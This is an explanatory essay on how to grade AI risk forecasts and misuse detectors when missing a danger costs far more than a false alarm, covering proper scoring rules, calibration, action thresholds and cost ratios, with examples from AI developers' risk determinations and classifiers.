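# Scoring AI Risk Forecasts When False Reassurance Costs Far More Than False Alarm

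## Two ways a risk forecast can be wrong

A risk forecast is a judgment about a danger, made before the answer is known. It may be a yes or a no (this AI model cannot help design a new weapon, this conversation is harmless) or a probability (a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050). Either kind can be wrong in two ways. A *false reassurance* rates a risk as low, or a case as harmless, when the danger is real. A *false alarm* reports a danger that does not exist. For yes-or-no judgments, statisticians call the first error a false negative and the second a false positive.

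The two errors seldom do equal harm. If a filter misclassifies a student's homework question as a weapons query, the student loses a few minutes, but if it misclassifies a weapons query as homework, people may die. The *cost ratio* (R) is the harm from one false reassurance divided by the harm from one false alarm, and for some AI risks it may be in the hundreds or thousands. Yet the most common way to grade yes-or-no judgments is to count how many were right, which treats the two errors as equally harmful (R = 1).

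### Three forecasts to grade

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a language model offered only to vetted users, concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists such a project now needs. Much of the evidence came from experts who worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (insight on a par with a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic holds the verdict "with some uncertainty". It had reached the same verdict about the previous model, Mythos 5, and called it "much less clear" than for earlier models.

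If the verdict is wrong, it is a very harmful false reassurance. A false alarm would lock legitimate biologists out of a model that could never have replaced the specialist. Anthropic accepted part of that second harm by restricting access to the model's research biology capabilities despite the negative verdict. This is consistent, because an unlikely danger can still be worth guarding against if its probability is above the *action threshold*, the level above which acting is expected to do less harm than not acting.

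*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review on the forum LessWrong, agreed with Anthropic but objected that the verdict may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the same verdict on the November successor and asked what higher number would have reversed it. Mowshowitz's question is the more awkward one for scoring such verdicts, because nobody can later mark a verdict right or wrong unless the laboratory sets the threshold beforehand. Even with a threshold, the truth may stay unknown, because a capability that no one tries to abuse leaves no evidence.

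A misuse detector makes the same kind of judgment thousands of times a day. Anthropic runs classifiers, small AI systems that flag risky requests, alongside its general-access model Claude Fable 5. When one flags a biology question, an older and less capable model answers instead. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries in this way. Anthropic accepted the many false alarms because it had found in its own tests that the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". In August 2026 it rewrote the classifiers' rules and cut the blocks by about 85%. This helps students and doctors, but the number of dangerous requests that now get through has to be measured separately.

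The Tumbler Ridge shooting is an example of a missed danger. In June 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged an account over conversations about gun violence but did not alert the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes the province's lawsuit, which alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and company leaders overruled them. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that earlier suits made a similar allegation about OpenAI's global affairs team and that OpenAI denies those claims. Whoever is right about the decision, the detector did flag the account, so scoring it alone would record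 a success, while scoring the whole process, including the decision not to alert the police, would record a false reassurance.

The third object is a probability with a date. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, launched a dashboard of forecasts by leading AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports four models' forecasts of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The median was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. For 2050 the models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts on the institute's panel had given 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

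Some people give much higher numbers. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for serious risks, likens the odds that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 to a coin toss. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the condition he attached in full, "Absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development". The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits it. If governments or companies do slow development down, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. Conditions can also change the probability considerably. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting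 Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's probability for 2030 rises from 0.08% if AI progresses slowly to 1% if it progresses rapidly.

Jurkovic's figure is about a hundred times the dashboard's. The two forecasts cover different events, since humanity could lose power without mass death, but that difference is very unlikely to explain the whole gap. Probably either the dashboard's figure is far too low or Jurkovic's is far too high. A single outcome will not settle which, because an event with a probability of 0.47% still happens about once in 213 tries. Probabilities therefore have to be graded in some way other than right or wrong.

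### Counting errors, and why accuracy misleads

Yes-or-no judgments are the easier place to start. Suppose a detector reads 100,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,008 | 98,992 | 100,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the danger is real, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of dangerous cases that the detector misses, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1,000 of 99,990, or about 1%. The last two rates have different denominators, which makes them easy to misread. Even with a false-positive rate of about 1%, only 8 of the 1,008 flagged conversations are harmful, so a reviewer will read 125 harmless conversations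 for every harmful one. This is more because the base rate is low than because the detector is poor.

*Accuracy* is the share of all judgments that are correct. This detector gets 98,998 of 100,000 right, an accuracy of just under 99%. A detector that never fires would score higher, at 99.99%, because it passes all 99,990 harmless conversations, even though it misses all 10 harmful ones.

The arithmetic goes wrong because accuracy gives misses and false alarms the same weight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes accuracy as a measure of expected loss in the special case where the two errors are equally harmful. Weighting them differently can reverse the ranking. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as R, the working detector's errors total 1,000 + 2R and the silent detector's total 10R, so the working detector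 does better whenever R exceeds 125. At R = 1,000, the totals are 3,000 and 10,000.

These points are fairly well known, but practice lags behind them. Flores and colleagues had a language model sort the evaluation methods in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, where more than half the papers used it. At the third, a health conference, a ranking measure was the most common. The language model will have made some errors, but probably not enough to overturn a majority that large.

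Forecasts of catastrophe have the same problem. Someone who has predicted every January that AI will not kill a tenth of humanity that year has always been right, but that record provides almost no information about next year.

### Scoring a probability

A yes-or-no answer also leaves out how probable the detector rated a problem. Two detectors may both pass the same conversation when one assigns a 2% probability and the other 49%, and the person who has to act would want to know which it was. So it makes sense to ask for the probability and grade that.

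A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. In the convention used here the number is a penalty, so lower is better; some of the literature flips the sign. Write p for the stated probability of the danger, and let y be 1 if the danger turns out to be real and 0 if it does not. The two commonest rules, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace to papers of 1950 and 1952, are:

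Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −log p if y = 1, and −log(1 − p) if y = 0

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1. Its original version ran from 0 to 2, according to the forum reference page *Scoring Rules*, so published figures are directly comparable only if they use the same version. The log score starts at 0 and has no upper limit.

If the two forecasts for 2030 concerned the same event, the 50% forecast would receive a Brier penalty of 0.25 and a log penalty (using natural logarithms) of 0.69 whether or not the catastrophe happened. The 0.47% forecast would receive penalties of 0.991 and 5.36 if it happened, and 0.00002 and 0.005 if it did not.

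Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. They are in fact strictly proper: any other report has a worse expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let q be the forecaster's real belief and p the report. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the report. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so reporting any number above or below q worsens the expected score.

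A rule can look fair and still lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between p and y, without the square. The expected penalty would then be q + p(1 − 2q), which grows with p whenever q is below one half. A forecaster who believed in a 6% chance of catastrophe would do best to report zero, and the rule would reward the same false reassurance about any rare disaster.

### Calibration, ranking and what neither supplies

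Propriety governs a forecaster's incentives. How good the forecasts are is a further matter, and it has two parts that can come apart.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives cases a 10% chance of being harmful, about one in ten turns out to be harmful. A good forecaster also ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

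A detector that gives every conversation a probability of 0.01% is perfectly calibrated on the 100,000 above but cannot distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. One that gives 90% to every harmful conversation and 80% to every harmless one ranks them perfectly, but anyone who took its probabilities literally would treat all 100,000 as probably harmful. Good ranking is enough when a team has a fixed quota to fill, such as the 50 worst conversations it can read in a day. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC and related measures for roughly that situation, where the decision-maker must pick the top cases and the size of the quota may vary. When each case needs its own decision, the probabilities must be well calibrated.

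Proper scores respond to both qualities, which is a good reason to prefer them, but they respond to one more than the other. The table below shows the total penalty for three ways of assigning probabilities to the same 100,000 conversations. The last row converts the working detector's flags into calibrated probabilities of 8 in 1,008 for a flagged conversation and 2 in 98,992 for the others.

| Probability of harm | AUC | Total Brier penalty | Total log penalty |
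|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every conversation | 0.5 | 10.000 | infinite |
| 0.01% for every conversation | 0.5 | 9.999 | 102.1 |
| 0.79% if flagged, 0.002% if not | 0.895 | 9.936 | 70.3 |

A detector that finds eight of the ten harmful conversations scores 0.6% better than one that finds nothing under the Brier score, and 31% better under the log score. Both scores are proper, meaning that they reward honest forecasts, and both were applied to the same forecasts. The gap arises because they give different weight to mistakes at each possible action threshold. The Brier score gives little weight to the very low thresholds at which someone facing a grave danger would want to act.

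Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that the choice of score must therefore depend on the application. Here, the score should penalize missed dangers more than false alarms without rewarding forecasters for reporting anything other than what they believe. Multiplying the Brier score's penalty for missed dangers by R would reward forecasters for overstating every risk, and their forecasts could no longer be used as probabilities.

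## Setting the cost ratio and the level of risk at which to act

The cost ratio, R, belongs in the decision. A forecaster reports an honest probability, p, and the person who has to act compares it with a threshold that depends on R. To find that threshold, let a false alarm cost 1, a false reassurance cost R, and a correct judgment cost nothing.

| | Danger is real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 1 |
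| Do not act | R | 0 |

Someone who acts wastes 1 if there is no danger, so the expected cost of acting is 1 − p. The expected cost of not acting is pR. Acting is cheaper when 1 − p < pR, which rearranges to

p > 1/(1 + R)

| Cost ratio (R) | Action threshold | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.0999% | 1 in 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,001 |

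If the two errors have equal costs, the rule is to act when harm is more likely than not. At R = 1,000, someone who is 99.8% sure that a case is harmless should still act on it. For large R, the threshold is about 1/R, so a tenfold error in R causes a roughly tenfold error in the threshold.

The base rate does not appear in the formula because p should already reflect it. For the flagged conversations in the earlier example, p is 8/1,008, so acting on the flags is better than ignoring them once R exceeds 125. We got the same threshold by comparing total errors.

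A detector's score can be used as p only if the score is calibrated. Flores and colleagues prove that, for calibrated scores, the threshold that minimizes cost equals the relative cost of a false alarm, which is 1/(1 + R) in the notation used here.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the formula to security teams that sort alerts about possible network attacks. They set the cost of closing a real attack at 10 and the cost of investigating a harmless alert at 1, which gives a threshold of 9.09%. In their simulations, this threshold cut the cost of errors by orders of magnitude compared with a display that led analysts to wait for 70% confidence. Some of that gain is built in, because the same costs set the threshold and scored the results. They also add a safety rule that analysts escalate any alert with "high" uncertainty, even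 below the threshold. But they define high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, a range centered on 50% instead of the 9.09% threshold. Analysts would already escalate every alert in that range, so the rule never changes a decision.

### The cost-loss model

The model for deciding when a risk is high enough to act on comes from weather forecasting. Flores and colleagues trace it to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings and a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier. A fruit grower can pay C to protect a crop against frost, or pay nothing and lose L if the frost comes. Protection costs C whether or not frost comes, while going without costs pL on average, where p is the probability of frost, so the grower should protect the crop when p > C/L. If heaters cost $1,000 and the crop is worth $20,000, the threshold is 5%.

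The model looks different from the table above because the grower pays C even when protection turns out to be the right choice. To convert it, subtract the best available cost in each kind of weather. On a frosty night the best choice costs C, so failing to protect wastes L − C. On a mild night the best choice costs nothing, so protecting wastes C. This gives

R = (L − C)/C = L/C − 1

and 1/(1 + R) is again C/L. For the grower, R is 19. Mistaking L/C for R hardly matters when the ratio is in the hundreds, but if L is only twice C it moves the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3.

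Two assumptions that suit an orchard fit AI less well. The heaters save the whole crop, whereas a filter on an AI model stops only some attackers. And the heaters cost the same whatever the weather, whereas blocking a vaccine researcher does harm that blocking a terrorist does not. A more general version allows for both:

R = (harm the action prevents if the danger is real − cost of acting in that case) / cost of acting if there is no danger

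If the top line is zero or negative, the action is not worth taking at any probability. Flores and colleagues consider a fixed cost of acting realistic in most cases, and warn that comparisons across actions with different costs are not valid unless the cost is fixed. The formula still works for a single decision.

### Estimating R

Estimating the cost ratio, R, has to start with a specific action, because each action against a danger has its own R. For example, shutting down a model and logging its biology conversations may guard against the same attack, but their cost ratios could differ by a factor of a thousand.

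Published definitions of catastrophe at least give a scale for the size of the loss. In the first version of its policy for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic (2023) had in mind "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", and noted that the worst cases could be much worse. That definition is out of date. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, and gives no general figure. The CB-2 threshold in the Mythos verdict, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons, is set by comparison with an event like COVID-19 or worse. Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page, on December 2, 2026.

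Anthropic's draft proposal for US legislation sets a much lower figure. It would have models blocked only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Using this figure instead of the 2023 one would cut R by a factor of hundreds. Both are minimums, though, and the calculation needs the average loss, which will be higher. Expressing R as a single number also requires putting a price on a life, and definitions of this kind imply a rough one. The draft's two limits imply $20 million per death or serious injury, and the 2023 limits imply something on the order of $100 million per death, though probably nobody intended either as a price.

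The loss must then include only harm that would not have happened anyway. In 2023 Anthropic counted only harm that "wouldn't have occurred without" the model, using what people could already do with search engines and textbooks as the baseline. It left other companies' language models out of that baseline to avoid a race to the bottom. Under the current policy, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by a "marginal risk analysis", which takes into account the risks that other AI systems pose regardless. If that analysis plays a major role, the board and an oversight trust must approve the decision.

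The newer baseline is the right one for a company asking what its own restraint would achieve, but it can understate what companies could prevent together. Suppose two companies each sell a model that would enable the same attack. If only one withdraws its model, the attacker uses the other, so each company calculates that its own restraint prevents nothing and sets R at zero or below. Yet if both withdrew, they would prevent the whole attack. A regulator who can bind both companies should therefore use a much higher R than either company would. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this problem by committing the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small.

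The remaining discount accounts for how well the action works. Suppose a company is deciding whether to limit a model's advanced biology features to vetted users. The figures are illustrative. The "danger" is that the model has the capability, which the evaluators are trying to determine.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss from a successful attack | $500 billion |
| Chance that the capability leads to a successful attack that would not otherwise have happened | 1% |
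| Share of that risk the restriction removes | 60% |
| Harm the restriction prevents if the danger is real | $3 billion |
| Cost of the restriction | $30 million |
| Action threshold | 1% |
| R | 99 |

Dividing $500 billion by $30 million would overstate R, because it treats every overlooked capability as a completed attack. It would give an R of almost 17,000 and a threshold for action of 0.006%. A forecast of the attack itself already includes the 1% chance that an overlooked capability leads to one, so its user should not discount for that chance again.

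The cost of a false alarm needs the same treatment. It includes delay, reviewers' time, lost trust, and scientific and defensive work that researchers cannot do by other means. People may also stop responding after repeated alarms. The biology filters on Claude Fable 5 illustrate some of these costs. Constantin reports that Anthropic loosened the filters in August 2026 but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so researchers in those fields still bear the cost. Work that researchers easily move to another model should count for much less than work that stops.

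The cost ratio also depends on whose costs are counted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Part of that loss to the company is only a transfer for society, because competitors pick up the customers. Most victims of a false reassurance are outside the company, so a developer that counts all its lost sales but only its own legal liability will arrive at a cost ratio that is far too low.

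### When people disagree about R

Most of these inputs will be uncertain by more than a factor of two, and some by more than a factor of ten. But a decision-maker only needs to know R precisely enough to decide whether to act.

Doctors may offer tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, to women whose risk is high enough, but Flores and colleagues report that experts disagree about the threshold. An older standard sets it at 1.66% and the US Preventive Services Task Force at 3%, which correspond to cost ratios of about 59 and 32. The disagreement affects only women whose risk falls between the two thresholds, since under either one a woman with a 5% risk should take the drug and a woman with a 1% risk should not. To find the ends of such a range, Flores and colleagues recommend asking when a threshold becomes too low for any realistic benefit to outweigh the harm of treatment,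 and when it becomes so high that no patient would insist on that much certainty before treatment.

In the biology example, suppose that experts' estimates of the chance of an additional successful attack run from 0.1% to 5%. R then runs from 9 to 499, and the threshold falls from 10% to 0.2%. Whichever estimate is right, the company should restrict the model if evaluators think it 15% likely to have the capability, and should not if they think it 0.1% likely. At 3%, the decision depends on R, so it helps to calculate where the decision changes. Here the restriction is worthwhile if the chance of an additional attack is above roughly one in 300. Experts can then debate whether the chance is above that level, which is a more specific question than how bad the outcome would be.

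A single decision-maker who is unsure about the loss can average the possible losses, but not the thresholds they imply. Suppose L is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 times C. The average loss is 505 times C, which gives a threshold of about 0.2%. Averaging the two thresholds, 10% and 0.1%, gives about 5%, which is roughly 25 times too high. The correct threshold depends mostly on the larger loss.

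### Watching, restricting and holding

Much of the difficulty also comes from treating the choice as all or nothing. A developer can watch (log and review how people use a model), restrict (add filters or limit access) or hold (delay release). Each step costs more than the last and prevents more harm. Suppose the danger would do 1,000 units of harm if it were real and nobody acted.

| Action | Cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Cheapest when p is |
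|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | below 0.5% |
| Watch | 1 | 200 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Restrict | 10 | 700 | 1.8% to 36% |
| Hold | 100 | 950 | above 36% |

Each boundary is the extra cost of the stronger action divided by the extra harm it prevents. Moving from watching to restricting costs 9 more and prevents 500 more units of harm, so it is justified above a probability of 9/500, or 1.8%. Moving from restricting the model to holding it costs 90 more and prevents only 250 more units, so holding is justified only above 36%. Compared with doing nothing, holding would seem justified at any probability above 10.5%. The comparison that matters is with the next-best action, although advocates of drastic measures and opponents of mild ones often compare them with inaction.

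Anthropic's changing position on pauses makes sense in these terms. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. R for holding is higher in both situations, because a pause prevents more harm when attackers cannot turn to a less careful company, and has a smaller downside when such a company cannot take the lead.

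The policy also leaves room for pauses in other circumstances. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This was a milder step than stopping development.

### Whether a large enough loss justifies anything

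Critics can object that the threshold for acting falls as the imagined loss grows, so anyone who wants a precaution can justify it by imagining a bigger catastrophe. If the loss is human extinction and R is a billion, a one-in-a-billion chance is enough to act on, but nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion one.

R counts only the loss that the action prevents. The median forecast on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard is a 0.47% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030. At that probability, an action that prevented the whole catastrophe would be justified if the loss were more than about 213 times the action's cost. No single company's filter could do that. If a filter removed 1% of the risk, the loss would have to be more than about 21,300 times the filter's cost. Counting only the prevented loss removes most of the exaggeration in practice, because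 the bigger the imagined catastrophe, the smaller the share of it that any one measure is likely to prevent. It does not solve the problem for an unlimited loss, since 1% of infinity is still infinite.

The better reply is that precautions can also cause catastrophes. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also expects AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Both have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and neither quantifies the risk. The mechanism is still plausible, and Amodei does not use it to reject all precaution, since he argues for slowing down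 in the same essay.

Once both errors can lead to catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe largely cancels out. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of catastrophe by a if the danger is real, and raises it by b, through some other route, if it is not. Let L be the loss and c the precaution's ordinary costs, which are the same whether or not the danger is real. Acting is worthwhile when

p × a × L > (1 − p) × b × L + c

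As L grows, c becomes negligible and the threshold approaches b/(a + b). If a is 10% and b is 0.1%, R levels off at 100 and the threshold at about 1%, no matter how bad the catastrophe is. The threshold then depends on a and b, two probabilities that people can at least try to estimate.

Opponents of a precaution can invent a value for b as easily as its supporters can invent one for L, so both sides should have to explain how the harm would occur and why the precaution would change its likelihood. If someone insists that the loss is infinite, every option that leaves some chance of catastrophe has an infinite expected loss, so the method cannot rank a ban above a filter, or either above doing nothing.

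## Keeping probabilities honest when one error costs more

The action threshold 1/(1 + R) works only if p is what the forecaster believes. People who fear missed dangers often want the score itself to penalize a miss more than a false alarm. The obvious way is to multiply the penalty by a weight, w, when the danger turns out to be real. Under the Brier score, the penalty for reporting p would then be w(1 − p)² if the danger is real and p² if it is not.

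### What the weight does to the report

As before, let q be the forecaster's belief and p the report. The expected penalty is

qw(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest where its slope, 2(1 − q)p − 2qw(1 − p), equals zero, which happens at

p = wq/(wq + 1 − q)

The weighted log score has its minimum at the same point. Forecasters do best by reporting w times their honest odds.

| Belief | Best report if w = 10 | Best report if w = 1,000 |
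|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.47% | 4.5% | 82.5% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 91% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 99.1% |

With a weight of 1,000, forecasters who believed the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 0.47% for 2030 would do best to publish 82.5%.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) explains that multiplying any proper score, not just these two, by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting their believed probabilities multiplied by the weights and rescaled to add up to one.

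A reader who knows w, and knows that the forecaster responded to it exactly, can recover the belief:

q = p/(p + w(1 − p))

If w equals the cost ratio R, the report passes 50% exactly when the forecaster's belief passes 1/(1 + R), so a reader who acts on any report above 50% will act at the right time. A reader who mistakes the inflated report for an ordinary probability will instead compare it with the usual threshold, which is about 0.1% at R = 1,000. That reader will act on any belief above about one in a million, because the cost ratio is counted twice.

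If the reader does not know w, a report of 50% could mean a belief of 50%, 9% or 0.1%. Rounding also loses information at the top of the scale. With w = 1,000 and reports in whole percentages, "99%" covers every belief from about 6% to 17%, and all higher beliefs round to 100%.

Combining reports causes further errors, even when everyone faces the same weight. Suppose two forecasters believe the risk is 0.01% and 1%, and report 9.1% and 91%. The average report is 50%, which converts back to a belief of 0.1%, but the average of their beliefs is 0.5%. Averaging before converting understates the risk fivefold, which is the kind of error the weighting was meant to prevent. The reader has to convert each report back to a belief before averaging.

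Weighting the score also builds one cost ratio into a probability that people with different cost ratios may need. In the earlier choice between watching, restricting and holding a model, one honest probability was enough for all three thresholds. Some proper scores emphasize low thresholds without distorting the reported probability. Weighting rare cases more heavily when training a classifier inflates its probabilities in the same way as the weighted score does.

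### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

The most extreme weighting counts only the cases in which disaster struck, so a forecaster scores best by always reporting 100%. The public judges forecasters in roughly this way after a catastrophe, though few people would design such a score on purpose. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for not warning the public. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

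Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because skilled forecasters will look bad whenever the audience pays attention only to extreme events. They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated observations of a quantity that averages zero. A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part of each observation, and the rest is noise. An "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and issues the same forecast every time. An "extremist" has the perfect forecaster's information but raises every forecast by 2.5 times the quantity's standard deviation.

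| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% | Log penalty, all cases | Log penalty, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

Over all cases the extremist is by far the worst forecaster. On the highest 5% of observations the extremist scores best, and switching from single-number forecasts to full probability distributions does not change that. This happens because the highest observations are high mostly due to noise. They average about 2.1, of which the perfect forecaster could foresee only about 0.7. The perfect forecaster therefore falls short by about 1.4, while the extremist overshoots by about 1.1.

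When most of the variation is predictable, the perfect forecaster also scores best on the extreme cases. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hard to foresee, which probably include catastrophes caused by a new technology.

Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. Of four statistical models, one that allowed volatility to change over time forecast growth best across all quarters. But in the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, a simpler model with constant volatility did better. Stranger still, in the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed worse at forecasting inflation in the current quarter than four quarters ahead.

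The remedy is to score every case, including those in which nothing happened. Evaluators can safely group cases by forecast, for example by counting how many of the dangers rated at 10% were real, but not by outcome. If investigators looked only at shootings, such as the one in Tumbler Ridge, they would conclude that the best misuse detector flags everybody. To judge a detector fairly, they would also need to know how many flagged users never harmed anyone.

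### Ordinary scores are not neutral either

Propriety leaves open which of two wrong forecasts scores better, and for rare dangers it is often the more reassuring one.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, worked out which direction of error several common scores penalize more. They found that for counts of independent events, such as the number of incidents in a year, the log score penalizes overestimating the rate by some factor more than underestimating it by the same factor. If the true rate is one incident a year, a forecast of ten adds 6.7 to the expected penalty, while a forecast of 0.1 adds only 1.4.

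They note that their method also covers yes-or-no events but leave out the details. The table shows how much each wrong report adds to the expected penalty when the true probability of a danger is 1%.

| Report | Added Brier penalty | Added log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (ten times too high) | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 0.1% (ten times too low) | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 0.001% (a thousand times too low) | 0.0001 | 0.059 |

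When the true risk is 1%, a forecaster who reports one in 100,000 can expect to beat one who reports 10% under both scores. But for a decision-maker with R = 1,000, the 10% forecast leads to the right action and the lower one leads to a false reassurance. The low forecaster's advantage depends on measuring errors as ratios. When the errors are equal in percentage points, the Brier score penalizes them equally, and in this example the log score penalizes the report that is too low more heavily. Ratios seem the better measure, though, because people who disagree about rare risks usually disagree by factors of ten or a hundred.

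Buchweitz and colleagues also tested real forecasts of US Covid-19 deaths. Forecasts shifted down got better log scores than forecasts shifted up by the same amount. The log score also penalized vague forecasts less than another common proper score, the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier penalties across every possible cutoff. Among ten leading forecasting teams, the four with the widest distributions ranked two places higher on average under the log score.

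These asymmetries give forecasters a reason to shade their reports if they suspect that conditions have changed since they collected their data. Buchweitz and colleagues show that such a forecaster can often improve the expected score by adjusting the spread of a forecast, even without knowing the direction of the change. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster can include this doubt in the probability itself. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report the average, 5.05%, which gives the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. That report is honest, unlike the inflated ones that outcome weighting produces.

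### Whether caution belongs in the forecast or in the action

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the consequences of a mistake should affect how much evidence scientists require. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should demand very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient. Rudner concluded that scientists must make ethical judgments in their work. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

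Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that if accepting hypotheses requires value judgments, scientists should not accept or reject them at all. They should report probabilities and let the people who act on them weigh the consequences. The action threshold relies on this division of labor. One yes-or-no verdict cannot suit everybody, because two users with the same evidence may need different answers if they weigh the two kinds of error differently.

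Rudner anticipated a reply like this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. This argument seems hasty, because a forecaster can hold a 2% degree of belief without treating the figure as settled, and proper scores require only the belief.

A more serious difficulty arises before anyone states a probability. Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientists risk error throughout their research, including when they choose methods and describe unclear evidence. The experts who rated Claude Mythos 5.1's help with attack scenarios from 0 to 4 made choices like these. An expert torn between a 2 and a 3 must pick one, and nobody attaches a probability to every such choice. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends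 Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which advisers must communicate. For example, an adviser who has to call a 4% risk either "low" or "moderate" must choose which mistake to risk.

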